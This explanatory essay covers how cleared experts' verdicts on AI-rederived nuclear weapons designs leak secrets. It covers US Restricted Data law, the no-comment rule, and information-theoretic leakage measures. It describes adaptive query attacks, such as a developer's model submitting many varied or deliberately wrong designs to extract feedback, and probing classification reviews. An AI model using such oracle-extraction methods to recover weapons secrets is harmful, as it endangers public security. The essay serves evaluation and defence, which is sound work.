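# Judging rederived weapons designs without confirming the secret ones

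## Why a verdict on a rederived design is itself sensitive

Rederivation means working out a secret design from open sources and reasoning, without access to the secret. A student and a journalist did this kind of work on nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and companies that build AI models now have to ask whether their models could do it too. Only a cleared expert, a specialist authorised by a government to know the classified facts, can judge whether a rederived design is right, but the verdict itself reveals part of the secret. A verdict here means any statement or signal, verbal or not, about whether a design is technically correct.

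Suppose a company whose model is being assessed asks it for a design in a field where a government keeps the working designs secret. The company's own physicists find no mistakes in the result, but none of them has ever seen a real design, so the company asks a cleared expert whether it is right. If she says yes, the company learns that the model's guesswork describes something that works. If she says no, it can rule out this version and have the model try another. If she talked freely about five earlier documents but stays silent about this one, her silence suggests that the design may be right. And if she shuts the laptop, asks who else has seen the file and calls a security officer, her reaction effectively confirms it.

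### Disclosure and confirmation

In these cases, the expert told the company no fact about the design that it did not already have on paper. Disclosure gives the listener a new fact, such as a number or a missed step, while confirmation removes doubt about a guess the listener already holds. Confirmation leakage occurs when an informed person's words or conduct convey secret knowledge by showing that a guess is right or wrong.

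Confirmation is valuable because a guess is of little use to someone who has several and can't tell which is right. Suppose the model has produced eight versions of the design, A to H, which differ in three either-or choices and look equally plausible. Only one works, and finding it by building them in random order would take between four and five attempts on average. A yes to version C ends the search and settles all three choices. A no leaves seven candidates, so it reveals less, though if only two versions had been left, it would have identified the working one just as a yes would. How much an answer reveals therefore depends on what the listener already believed and on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the answer is if the design is right than if it is wrong.

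Almost nobody can test even one design by building it. OpenAI's *Deep research*, the February 2025 safety document for an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, notes that governments tightly control fissile material and the equipment for producing it, and that both are expensive and hard to conceal. For someone who can't run a trial, an expert's word is the only easy test. The same scarcity also supports an argument for worrying less, since a correct design can't become a weapon without material. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) relies on similar reasoning. It reports that xAI did not evaluate nuclear or radiological capabilities, and it cites the strength of existing nonproliferation regimes in rating its models' general risk of enabling malicious use as low. This reasoning is fair for a lone amateur, but it has less force for a state that has material, or expects to get it,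 and is unsure of its design.

A promise not to disclose secrets can still leave an adviser free to confirm them. *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson's analysis of how US nuclear secrecy law applies to AI, recounts how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to advise him on the condition that he would provide no classified information, according to the article *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*. Such a condition does not by itself stop an informed adviser from steering a student by which parts of the design he questions and which he lets pass, whether or not Dyson did so. The organisers of a 1960s experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory had to manage the same risk when physicists without access to the secrets attempted a design.

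The US government recognises this hazard in its own rules. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014), a bulletin for people with access to classified information, explains that commenting on leaked secrets can do more damage than the leak alone, because the comment confirms the information's location, classified status or accuracy. It defines a comment as any activity that would let an uncleared person locate the information or confirm that it is classified or accurate. Under that definition, even a nonverbal reaction such as shutting the laptop could well count as a comment.

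### Clearance and Restricted Data

Classified information is information that a government has formally decided to protect against unauthorised disclosure. A clearance is the government's decision that a particular person may have access to it, up to some level. The US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in increasing order of the damage officials expect disclosure to cause. A cleared person must also have a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular information, so employing a former weapons scientist does not give a developer the right to a verdict on a rederived design.

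US law has a separate category for nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing special nuclear material and using it to generate energy, except for data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. The definition includes no condition about who produced the data or how.

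Restricted Data is classified from the moment it is created, whether by a weapons laboratory or an undergraduate, while most other secrets become classified only when an official decides they should be. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret." Zhang and Henderson argue that it also covers AI output, and that a model which assembled a design from public sources could well be communicating Restricted Data. They draw on a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had put together from interviews and public material. The government conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that combining it was dangerous. A judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. Language models are also good at combining scattered public facts, so the analogy is hard to dismiss, but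 the ruling does not bind other courts, and extending the doctrine to AI is Zhang and Henderson's argument, not settled law.

The regulation is less absolute than the slogan. Officials presume that new information within the definition is classified until the Energy Department's Director of Classification decides. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that private people generate without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. A developer could therefore hold a document for some time while its legal status is unsettled and nobody may discuss whether it is accurate.

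A rederivation usually starts from information that isn't secret. Under the same Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume that basic physics, chemistry and engineering are unclassified and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data. A model reasoning from these basics towards a detailed design crosses the line between the two categories partway through its working, and the text may not show where.

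### The dilemma

Without a verdict, the developer cannot tell whether its model is dangerous or only sounds knowledgeable. Trials in chemistry and biology give some idea of how much a model can get wrong while sounding knowledgeable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the September safety report on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes trials in which specialists and non-specialists tried to plan chemical and biological attacks with the model's help. Reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors of scale, and figures for yield and dose that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while the others carried them into their plans. In nuclear weapon design, many of the people who know how to challenge a model hold clearances, and most of the developer's staff do not.

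OpenAI ran into this limit in 2025. It tested its model with 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and a further set on expert and tacit knowledge, all without classified information or Restricted Data. OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully assist weapons development, but said that the lack of secret material limited OpenAI's ability to assess certain steps and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's involvement. The model is now old, but the limit came from secrecy law and still applies to newer models.

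Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that there is much to assess. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a filter against revealing nuclear secrets is moot if the model never had access to them. This is sound for recall, but rederivation depends on inference, and it is possible in principle to infer what one was never told. Zhang and Henderson treat Phillips as a counterexample, but he is a weaker one than he seems, because the public cannot check whether his bomb would have worked. They report that the government classified his paper, which shows only that officials thought it needed protection. Khlaaf's doubt about present models is also an empirical claim, and testing it properly requires a verdict on whether a model's design would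 work.

A verdict gives the developer knowledge that it was not cleared to have. If the expert confirms the design, the forty pages of model output in the company's logs and on employees' laptops become a design known to work, stored without protection, and the model that wrote them can probably write them again. The company's legal position may also worsen. The criminal provisions that Zhang and Henderson describe depend partly on whether someone had "reason to believe" that others would use the data to injure the United States. Once a cleared expert had confirmed the design, the developer would find it hard to argue that it thought the output was nonsense.

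The dilemma can be eased if the government learns the answer and the developer learns something else. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that NNSA staff probed the company's models for a year and then gave it a list of risk indicators, written at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and benign.

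The arrangement depends on a willing government. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute*, 2026). A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) raised the possibility that the order would affect the nuclear work. Governments also test models through other channels. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic had the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute run independent assessments that covered nuclear risk.

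### Who learns from a verdict

The verdict's obvious audience is the developer, which holds the output and asked the question, but users can also learn it from what the model refuses. Suppose the company responds to the expert's visit by training its model to refuse any discussion of version C while still discussing the other seven versions. A patient user who tries all eight can then learn the verdict without meeting the expert. A filter that blocks the whole subject reveals only that the subject is off limits, which the user already knew. Blocking too much hinders legitimate work, and Anthropic admits in its September system card that its cybersecurity filters stop some benign requests. But refusing harmless and harmful questions alike protects secrecy better because it reveals less.

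Outsiders can learn from a decision to publish or restrict information. When the Secretary of Energy classifies privately generated information, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the department to notify the public in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The notice need not give any details, but readers can infer from it that a private party has produced something the government wants to protect. Similarly, a report that a model has worked out a correct design from open sources shows that it can be done and gives others a reason to try, even if the report doesn't name the design. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a programme of the industry body for leading AI companies, covers both dangers as information hazards and attention hazards. The forum releases material from the programme only after domain experts have reviewed it.

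### Three questions for an evaluator

A developer that asks "is this dangerous?" may want to know whether the subject is sensitive, whether the output is correct, or whether the model raises the risk of someone building a weapon. An expert who is not sure which question she is answering can easily reveal whether the output is correct while trying to answer one of the others.

You can mostly tell whether a subject is sensitive by reading public lists, such as the regulation's list of areas presumed to be Restricted Data. Anthropic's classifier answers roughly this question. On several hundred synthetic test prompts, it caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. In live traffic it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, but reviewing flagged conversations in groups corrected those errors without anyone having to check weapon physics.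 However, asking whether a topic is sensitive is different from asking whether a particular passage is classified. The Department of Energy forbids its people to comment on either the classified status or the accuracy of published secrets.

Judging whether an output is correct requires knowing the secret. Risk depends on the model and the people who might use it, and can be higher or lower than correctness alone would suggest. In the chemical and biological tests, Anthropic's experts scored uplift (how much the model helped) from 0 to 4 and feasibility separately from 0 to 3. A flawless answer can still score zero for uplift if it contains nothing beyond textbooks. A group of the company's science fellows found that the model contributed substantially to choosing and refining an approach, yet reviewers rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible. A grader who looked only for a workable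 plan would have recorded a near-failure and missed the model's contribution.

An assessment of a model's risk can still reveal whether a design is correct if both judgments rest on the same evidence. When a developer submits a single document and is told that its model poses a high risk, it has in effect received a verdict on the document. An assessment based on several hundred outputs, some right and some wrong, can support the same conclusion about risk without letting the developer trace it to any one of them.

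## How much a yes or no reveals

An evaluator can put a number on what an expert's answer gives away. The calculation starts with the prior, which is what the developer believed before the answer came. Suppose the developer thinks that a design is 60% likely to be right. Its prior odds are the probability that the design is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After the answer the developer has new odds, the posterior odds, and one multiplication leads from the old to the new:

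posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With P for probability, the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = P(answer if the design is right) / P(answer if the design is wrong)

The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one. The rule for updating odds is a form of Bayes' theorem, and codebreakers relied on it. Turing (2015) called it the factor principle and used it to compare possible cipher keys in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper that the British government kept secret for decades.

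### One verdict and two marks

Suppose the expert calls 95% of right designs "correct", and 5% of wrong ones. If she says "correct", the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, which raises the developer's odds that the design is right from 1.5 to 28.5 and the probability from 60% to about 97%. If she says "wrong", the odds are divided by 19 and fall to about 0.08, a probability of about 7%.

Suppose instead that she gives no verdict, but an official puts a protective mark on 99% of right designs and 90% of wrong ones. The ratio is 1.1, so a mark raises the developer's confidence that the design is right from 60% to only about 62%. If the official marks right and wrong designs equally often, for instance because the mark depends only on the subject, the ratio is 1 and the developer's confidence stays at 60%.

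Under the 99/90 scheme, a mark raises the developer's confidence only to 62%, but a missing mark reveals much more. The official leaves 1% of right designs and 10% of wrong ones unmarked, so a missing mark has a ratio of 0.1 and lowers the developer's confidence from 60% to 13%. This would happen to about one design in twenty. An evaluator has to work out the ratio for every possible response, including silence, because a scheme that usually reveals little can reveal a lot when the usual response doesn't come.

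Weak signals also build up. If 31 officials independently marked the design at these rates, their ratios would multiply to about 19, the same as for the single verdict. Thirty-one marks from one office would be much weaker evidence, since an office that marked a design once will probably mark it again. To multiply his factors, Turing also required the pieces of evidence to be independent of one another, both when the theory is true and when it is false.

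### Bits

Odds suit a single design. For comparing kinds of feedback across many designs, it is easier to count in bits. Quanta Magazine (2022) gives the formula of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory:

I = log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability of an event before it happens, and I is the information it carries. An answer carries more information the less the listener expected it. A coin toss carries one bit, and an answer with a one-in-eight chance carries three. Bits from successive answers add up.

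When the expert sometimes errs, part of the surprise in her answer comes from her errors and has nothing to do with the secret. A lecture from Aarhus University (2025) deals with this by defining leakage as initial uncertainty minus remaining uncertainty. Uncertainty is the average number of bits that the truth would carry. For a developer at 60%, this is

0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits

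The expert's verdict leaves an average of 0.28 bits of uncertainty about whether the design is correct, so it reveals 0.69 bits. The 99/90 mark reveals about 0.03 bits, and the mark that ignores correctness reveals none.

### Ten choices and 1,024 candidates

Suppose an invented design involves ten choices, each between option A and option B, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidates. Suppose also that exactly one works, the developer has no idea which, and the expert always answers truthfully. The developer needs ten bits of information to identify the working candidate, and the kind of feedback determines how quickly it gets them.

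| Feedback on each submission | Submissions needed | Average bits in the first answer | Average chance of naming the right design after one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on the whole design | About 512 on average | 0.01 | 2 in 1,024 |
| Number of correct choices | At most 10 | 2.7 | 11 in 1,024 |
| Each choice marked right or wrong | 1 | 10 | Certain |

If the yes or no covers the whole design, the developer can only test the candidates one at a time. The right one is equally likely to be at any position in the order, so on average it comes about 512th. Changing the order doesn't help, because each "no" rules out only the candidate submitted.

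A count lets the developer test one choice at a time. The developer submits a design with option A throughout and learns, say, that six choices are correct. It then changes the first choice to B and submits again. If the count rises to seven, B is right, and if it falls to five, A is right. Doing the same for the second to ninth choices brings the total to ten submissions. The tenth choice needs no test because the first count gave the number of correct As. If six of the first nine choices are A, for example, the tenth must be B.

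The developer needs fewer than ten counts. OEIS's *A303735*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, shows that seven are enough for ten two-way choices, even if the developer has to submit all seven designs before seeing any result. According to *On the Query Complexity of Black-Peg AB-Mastermind* (2016), Erdős and Rényi analysed the problem in 1963, before the board game Mastermind existed. It also closely resembles finding defective coins with a scale that shows only how many of the coins on it are defective. Lu and Ye (2020), in *A bridge between the minimal doubly resolving set problem in (folded) hypercubes*, use this link to calculate how many counts suffice for larger numbers of choices. For 90 two-way choices, 37 are enough, although there are about 10²⁷ candidate designs, too many for anyone to search with a yes or no on each. Extra complexity therefore protects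 a design well against yes-or-no answers but badly against counts.

Marking each choice right or wrong reveals every correct choice at once. Whatever the developer submits, it can keep the choices marked right and switch the others. An expert who circles the doubtful lines in a document is giving this kind of feedback, and a remark that a design is "mostly right" gives a rough count of the correct choices. Response times can also reveal which choices are right. Openwall's history of password security describes a character-by-character timing leak in the password check of the early TENEX operating system. An attacker could use such a leak to find a password one character at a time instead of guessing it whole.

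A deliberately wrong submission can be the most informative one. Quanta Magazine describes a player of the word game Wordle who has narrowed the answer down to CATCH, HATCH, MATCH and similar words. The player learns more by guessing CHIMP, which can't be the answer, because the feedback on its letters helps tell the remaining words apart. A developer's model could submit wrong designs for the same purpose, so an evaluator can't assume that feedback on an obviously wrong submission is harmless.

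### The rare yes

A developer guessing blindly among the 1,024 candidates has a 1-in-1,024 chance of a "yes", which would carry log₂(1,024), or ten bits. A "no" carries log₂(1,024/1,023), about 0.0014 bits. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average is

(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.01 bits

The small amounts of information from each "no" add up. After 512 of them, the developer has ruled out half the candidates and gained one bit, so a "yes" on the next submission would reveal only nine more. The total is ten bits whenever the "yes" comes.

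An evaluator who approves the scheme because it leaks an average of only 0.01 bits is accepting a small chance that the first answer reveals the whole secret. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) calls the leakage from one observed answer dynamic and the leakage from the scheme as a whole static. The average is also this low only if the developer guesses blindly. If its model is good enough for the first submission to have a 60% chance of being right, a truthful yes or no leaks 0.97 bits on average, nearly a hundred times as much.

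Uncertainty measured in bits can also hide how easy a secret is to guess. Suppose the developer gives one candidate a 50% chance and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,023. Its uncertainty is about six bits, the same as for 64 equally likely candidates, yet its first guess has an even chance of being right. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, concludes that Shannon's measures do not give very satisfactory security guarantees, and describes an alternative based on how vulnerable a secret is to guessing. A yes or no on the whole design doubles a blind guesser's average chance of naming the right candidate, from 1 to 2 in 1,024. On the alternative measure, that doubling is a leak of one bit, compared with 0.01 bits on Shannon's.

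Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) includes a version of the guessing measure for an adversary who gets several tries, which would suit a state able to build and test only a few designs. Teaching slides from École Polytechnique also cover adversaries who benefit from a partly correct guess or are penalized for a wrong one. An evaluator should therefore report both the bits and the recipient's chance of guessing right before and after the answer.

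### Questions that build on earlier answers

A series of answers can reveal a whole design even if each answer gives away at most one bit. The developer could ask the expert whether the first choice should be A, then ask about the second, and have the design after ten permitted answers. Slides from the University of Liège show the same method finding a number among 64 in six questions, each of which halves the possibilities.

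The same question can also reveal more if the developer asks it later. A "no" to "is it this design?" reveals 0.0014 bits at the start, but a full bit after the developer has settled nine of the ten choices, because only two candidates are left. A reviewer who rated the question by itself would approve it both times.

Two answers that are harmless separately can be revealing together. If the expert reports that five of a design's ten choices are correct, the developer has no better than an even chance of guessing whether any particular choice is right. If she then reports six for a design that differs only in the fourth choice, the developer knows that the new fourth choice is correct.

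Statisticians have studied this problem because it undermines their own tests. A researcher who checks a hypothesis against held-out data gets a valid result the first time, but if that result shapes the next hypothesis, the next test is no longer independent of the data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why guarantees for separate tests then fail. If the earlier answers amount to k bits, they could have come out in up to 2ᵏ ways, and each could lead to a different next question.

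Reviewing an expert's answers one question at a time soon stops giving any assurance, because each answer can influence the next question. Suppose a question chosen in advance has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing something it shouldn't. After five yes-or-no answers, there are 32 possible next questions, and the upper limit on that chance rises to 3.2%. After ten, there are 1,024, and the limit passes 100%, so the original assurance no longer guarantees anything. This is a worst case, but an evaluator who has checked only single questions can't rule it out.

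A contestant in a machine learning competition can sometimes work out the hidden answers from scores alone. In 2017 Kaggle asked contestants to sort cervical scans into three categories. Each contestant could submit predictions for the 512 test images up to five times a day and got back a single score for the whole set. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) describes choosing predictions so that each possible combination of labels for a small batch of images would produce a different score. After 98 submissions he had all 512 labels and stood fourth among 848 contestants, without having trained a classifier. The labels hold about 812 bits, so he learned more than eight bits per score on average, an amount that the daily limit on submissions did not restrict.

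Whitehill fell to 225th when Kaggle ranked the contestants on a larger set of images, most of which he had never probed. A government can't protect itself in the same way, because it has no second secret to use in place of the first.

Much cruder feedback can also leak information. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack in which a contestant submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score above one half, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. A single score reveals almost nothing about any one label, but the vote does better than chance, and its advantage grows with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt call the usual defences, rounding the scores and limiting how often people may submit, "poorly understood heuristics".

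However, Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 real submissions from another Kaggle competition and found little sign that contestants had fitted their work to the hidden labels. People who are trying to solve the problem do not usually extract the answers by accident. This is somewhat reassuring about a developer acting in good faith, but less so about one whose model can write hundreds of slightly different designs in an afternoon and adjust them after every answer.

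How much the answers reveal also depends on who shares them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that Blum and Hardt's remedy, which releases a new score only for a clear improvement, holds up fairly well against many submissions but may still be vulnerable when someone uses many accounts. The equivalent here would be two developers, or a developer and its contractor, comparing what experts had told each of them. Noise, caps on questions and limits on total leakage can all help, but any limit on the total must cover everyone who might pool their answers.

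### What the numbers leave out

The prior is usually a guess. A developer that gave the design a 10% chance of being correct would raise that to 68% after hearing the expert say "correct", and one that gave it 90% would go to more than 99%. Outsiders who hear the verdict have their own priors, which the evaluator can't ask about. The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the prior, so it is the better figure to limit, with results also given for several priors. But the ratio can also be a guess, because few people outside the expert's office know how often she says "correct" about wrong designs, and what listeners learn depends on how often they think she does.

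In one example, Turing put the chance that a cipher followed a certain rule at about one in five million, admitting that part of the estimate was "a complete guess". Three messages that all fitted the rule then raised the odds to about 60 to 1 in its favour. Had his guess been ten times too high, the odds would still have been about 6 to 1. Strong evidence can make up for a poor prior, but a mark with a ratio of 1.1 barely changes the developer's odds. Turing also warned that there may be theories nobody has suggested yet. A calculation that allows only for "right" and "wrong" leaves out a design that is partly right, or an expert who fell silent because of a rule unrelated to the design.

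Bits do not measure harm either. Suppose 32 of the 1,024 candidates work instead of one. A "yes" now carries five bits instead of ten, but it still gives the developer a working design, and getting one takes about 31 submissions on average instead of 512. A bit count also weights all choices equally. If textbooks settle nine of the ten choices and the last is the main obstacle, the one bit about that choice helps a weapons programme more than the other nine together.

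Counting bits also leaves out whether the recipient has the material and skill to build the design. If a state has both and is choosing between two designs, a single bit could be enough to decide.

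## What a cleared expert may lawfully say

US nuclear secrecy law forbids certain kinds of statement to people without clearance, however little the statement gives away, and sets no limit in bits on what an expert may reveal. The central prohibition is the no-comment rule (section 1045.65 of the Code of Federal Regulations), under which a person with access to Restricted Data must not "confirm or expand upon" the classification status or technical accuracy of known or suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. The rule also covers two related categories, one mostly about the military use of nuclear weapons and the other about foreign nuclear programmes. The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) explains to the department's employees and contractors how to follow the rule.

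The words "expand upon" rule out corrections. An expert who tells a developer that its design would work with a different seventh choice has supplied the missing part and confirmed the rest. The word "suspected" means she must also keep quiet about a passage she only thinks may be secret.

The Department of Energy interprets the ban on confirming accuracy as also covering statements that a design is hopeless, though a literal reading might allow them. Its October 2014 training briefing on the bulletin treats whether something will work as part of its accuracy. The briefing warns employees against saying that a published yield was far too low, or that they hope terrorists read an article because "the design was a joke". An expert trying to calm a worried developer might say something similar.

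### What counts as a comment

The briefing applies the bulletin's broad definition of a comment to everyday cases, most of which have a close equivalent in an AI assessment. The equivalents in the last column are analogies, not department rulings.

| Action in the briefing | Comment? | Equivalent in an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page that contains classified information | No | Reading an output |
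| Emailing a colleague the link with the note "FYI" | No | Forwarding an output without remarks |
| Emailing the link with a note to look at paragraph 3 | Yes | Pointing to a line in an output |
| Adding the page to a collection that contains only classified examples | Yes | Putting the sensitive outputs in their own folder |
| Keeping a book with notes on its technical accuracy in the margins | Yes | Grading an output line by line |
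| Circulating a summary of an article | Depends on the summary | Summarising an output for the developer |

The ban on selective collections matters most for an evaluator. Cleared staff may collect articles on a sensitive subject, but they may not limit the collection to articles that contain secrets. If an expert reads 300 outputs and sends back only the twelve that "deserve another look", her selection is probably a comment on all 300, even if she writes nothing about the physics.

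Staff must not annotate published material to show that it contains secrets or that a secret passage is accurate. If someone does, a derivative classifier (a person trained to decide from existing written guidance whether a document contains classified information) has to review the annotated copy, and the copy needs the protection the guidance prescribes. Even a tick in the margin can therefore turn a public page into a secret document. An expert who needs notes during an assessment should take them on a secure system and expect that the developer will never see them.

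Refusing to comment can also reveal the answer. The briefing gives the example of an official who is asked whether there are nuclear weapons in each of three countries and answers "no" for country X, "no" for country Y and "no comment" for country Z. The bulletin instead suggests a reply that covers the whole subject, such as "We do not comment on this type of information."

The bulletin permits an employee in official discussions to comment on specific information that she knows is unclassified, but using this permission can lead an expert into the same pattern. She could confirm that a model has a piece of textbook physics right. But if she confirms the first three steps of a derivation and declines to discuss the fourth, the developer learns where the secret begins. The briefing advises speakers to consider setting ground rules before any questions. If an expert announces at the start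 that she will discuss no designs, her later refusals reveal less.

An authorised person who intentionally verifies a secret to someone without clearance faces administrative, civil or criminal penalties, depending on how serious the case is. Part 1045, which contains the no-comment rule, also allows administrative sanctions for other violations, from a reprimand to dismissal. An expert who accidentally reveals something secret faces less legal danger than one who deliberately confirms a design, but she could still lose her job.

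The department can officially confirm a secret, under separate security procedures, where safety, public health or another concern requires it. The expert can't grant an exception herself, so a developer that needs a verdict has to persuade the department.

### Whether the rules are current

The bulletin is twelve years old but may well still be in force. The Department of Energy's web page for Revision 2, dated January 2015, mentions no replacement, and slides from EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, present it as the guidance for cleared staff. An evaluator should still ask the department's Office of Classification, which issued the bulletin, whether it applies. The bulletin also quotes an outdated version of the no-comment rule, which covered only "classified information in the public domain". The present wording, which refers to suspected secrets, dates from a December 2018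 rewrite in the Code of Federal Regulations, so an evaluator who relies on the bulletin alone would miss it.

The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule dated 29 May, would have ended Part 1045 five years after 13 July 2026 unless the department extended it. The rule was part of a programme to set such expiry dates for energy regulations. The department withdrew it on 9 July after receiving objections, according to a law firm's summary, Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). On 13 July, the online Code of Federal Regulations listed no expiry section in the contents of Part 1045.

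The Department of Energy had proposed identical changes on the same day in May, and Foley & Lardner reported in July that this proposal was still pending. Even if the department adopts it, the Atomic Energy Act, which Part 1045 only implements, would remain in force. If Part 1045 expired, the procedures and the no-comment rule in its present form would end, but Restricted Data would still exist.

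### Whether unpublished output is "open literature"

The no-comment rule covers information in the open literature, but official definitions differ on whether that includes a company's model output that has never left its servers. Part 1045 does not define "open literature". The bulletin defines it as public-domain resources and publicly available copyrighted resources, and gives publications and presentations as examples. Unpublished output doesn't fit that definition. The department's briefing, issued a few weeks later, defines open literature as "information outside of the Federal Government", which would include a company's private files.

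The department's own examples support the broader definition, although a lawyer could argue for the narrower one because the bulletin is the policy and the briefing only explains it. In one example, a colleague asks whether officials are holding up the publication of Jim's book about his work on nuclear weapons. An employee should not reply that the review is slow because the book contains a lot of classified information. The book is unpublished, yet the department treats remarks about it as comments. The example isn't decisive, because Jim had worked on weapons, unlike a developer's model. But if the public can get the same answer from the model by asking it the same question, the output is closer to a publication than to an unpublished manuscript.

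The expert would not be free to speak even if this argument succeeded. Part 1045 defines classified matter as anything that "contains or reveals" classified information, and a note saying that a design is right could reveal some. The regulation's provisions on foreign nuclear programmes address this danger. Officials can remove information about such programmes from the Restricted Data category so that intelligence agencies can handle it more easily. An evaluation that relies on US Restricted Data stays in the category unless officials specifically decide to remove it, and an evaluation that could reveal the US data cannot be removed. An expert's assessment of a model's output also relies on secret knowledge, so it would be odd if she could give it to a company just because the output was unpublished.

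Part 1045 applies to anyone, including a company, who generates information that could be Restricted Data, so a developer that has never signed a security agreement may still have to protect what its model wrote. It is less clear whether the no-comment rule binds a retired weapons designer working as a consultant. The rule covers people "with access", and the regulation doesn't specify whether that includes someone who has lost her clearance but remembers the secrets. She should check what she signed when she was employed.

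### Learning the status but not the accuracy

Cleared staff may not tell an uncleared person that a document is under review for classification, or what the review found. The bulletin makes one exception, allowing the person who submitted the document to learn its classification status. There is no matching exception for technical accuracy. On paper, then, a developer could submit a model's output and lawfully learn that it is classified without learning whether it is right.

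Anyone who possesses matter that potentially contains Restricted Data and intends to release it must first have the department's Director of Classification or another authorised official review it. This could apply to a company that wants to print a sample of its model's nuclear answers in a safety report.

How much the status reveals about accuracy depends on how the reviewer determines it. Derivative classifiers usually work from a classification guide, a written list of what is classified and at what level. If a guide made every detailed design in some field Secret, a reviewer would mark both correct and incorrect designs Secret, and the developer would learn only that its output was detailed. If the guide instead made Secret only the fact that the fourth of ten choices must be B, the reviewer would mark a document with B and pass an otherwise identical document with A, so the status would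 reveal the fourth choice with certainty.

Real guides probably contain entries of both kinds. If reviewers marked 99% of right designs and 20% of wrong ones as classified, a developer that was 60% confident in its design would become 88% confident on hearing "classified" and about 2% confident on hearing "unclassified". Neither answer mentions accuracy, and the bulletin permits both.

A less scrupulous developer could also submit many versions, changing one choice at a time, announcing each time that it intends to publish, and noting which changes alter the result. The regulation's section on reviews sets no limit on submissions. Officials would presumably notice ten nearly identical documents from one company, but they might not notice if ten people each submitted one.

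A finished document containing Restricted Data carries a level on its front page, based on how much damage disclosure would do. It must also identify the guide or source document the reviewer used. Agencies may mark each paragraph separately, though the regulation doesn't require this for Restricted Data. If each paragraph of an output covers one choice and the marks depend on accuracy, returning the marked copy would in effect grade each choice. A developer should therefore ask for a single status for the whole document, and an evaluator should refuse to supply more.

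Even the timing of an answer may reveal something. When a classifier finds no applicable guide, the matter goes to the Director of Classification, who has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance covers it. If it doesn't, the regulation allows 90 days from receipt to decide whether to classify it as new information. A developer that knew these deadlines could treat a quick answer as a hint that existing guidance covered what its model had found.

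### Whether a wrong design can be Restricted Data

If wrong designs could never be Restricted Data, telling a developer that its design is classified would reveal that at least part of the design is right. The definition of Restricted Data gives some protection against this, because it covers "all data concerning" the design of atomic weapons and does not require the data to be true. Zhang and Henderson rely on that breadth to argue that AI output can be Restricted Data. If the definition applies regardless of where data came from, it could also apply regardless of whether the design works.

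Other parts of the regulation suggest that accuracy affects whether a design is Restricted Data. The regulation defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", and a wrong design is hardly a fact or knowledge, though it may still be data. Officials presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives, "whether in the active stockpile or retired", are Restricted Data, and that phrase suggests weapons that somebody built. A drawing of a device that would never explode may not be the design of a nuclear explosive.

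Whether new information can be classified also depends partly on whether it is correct. The information must concern one of the listed subjects, and its release must reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to national defence and security. The Director of Classification considers, among other things, whether the information would significantly help adversaries develop a weapon or help terrorists make one. A completely wrong design would seem to help neither. The Director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

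A classified design doesn't necessarily work. Few wrong designs are completely wrong, and one with nine correct choices out of ten could help an adversary a great deal, so the Director could classify it to protect those nine. Knowing that a design fails can also be useful. If a weapons laboratory once spent years on an approach that looks promising but doesn't work, that knowledge would save another country the same years of work.

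New information is presumed protected until the Director decides, so a wrong design starts out with the same protection as a right one. During this period, a design's status depends on its subject and reveals almost nothing about its accuracy. Once the Director applies the test of risk, a harmless design should lose its protection and a dangerous one should keep it. The developer therefore learns most about the design's accuracy when the Director applies the test properly.

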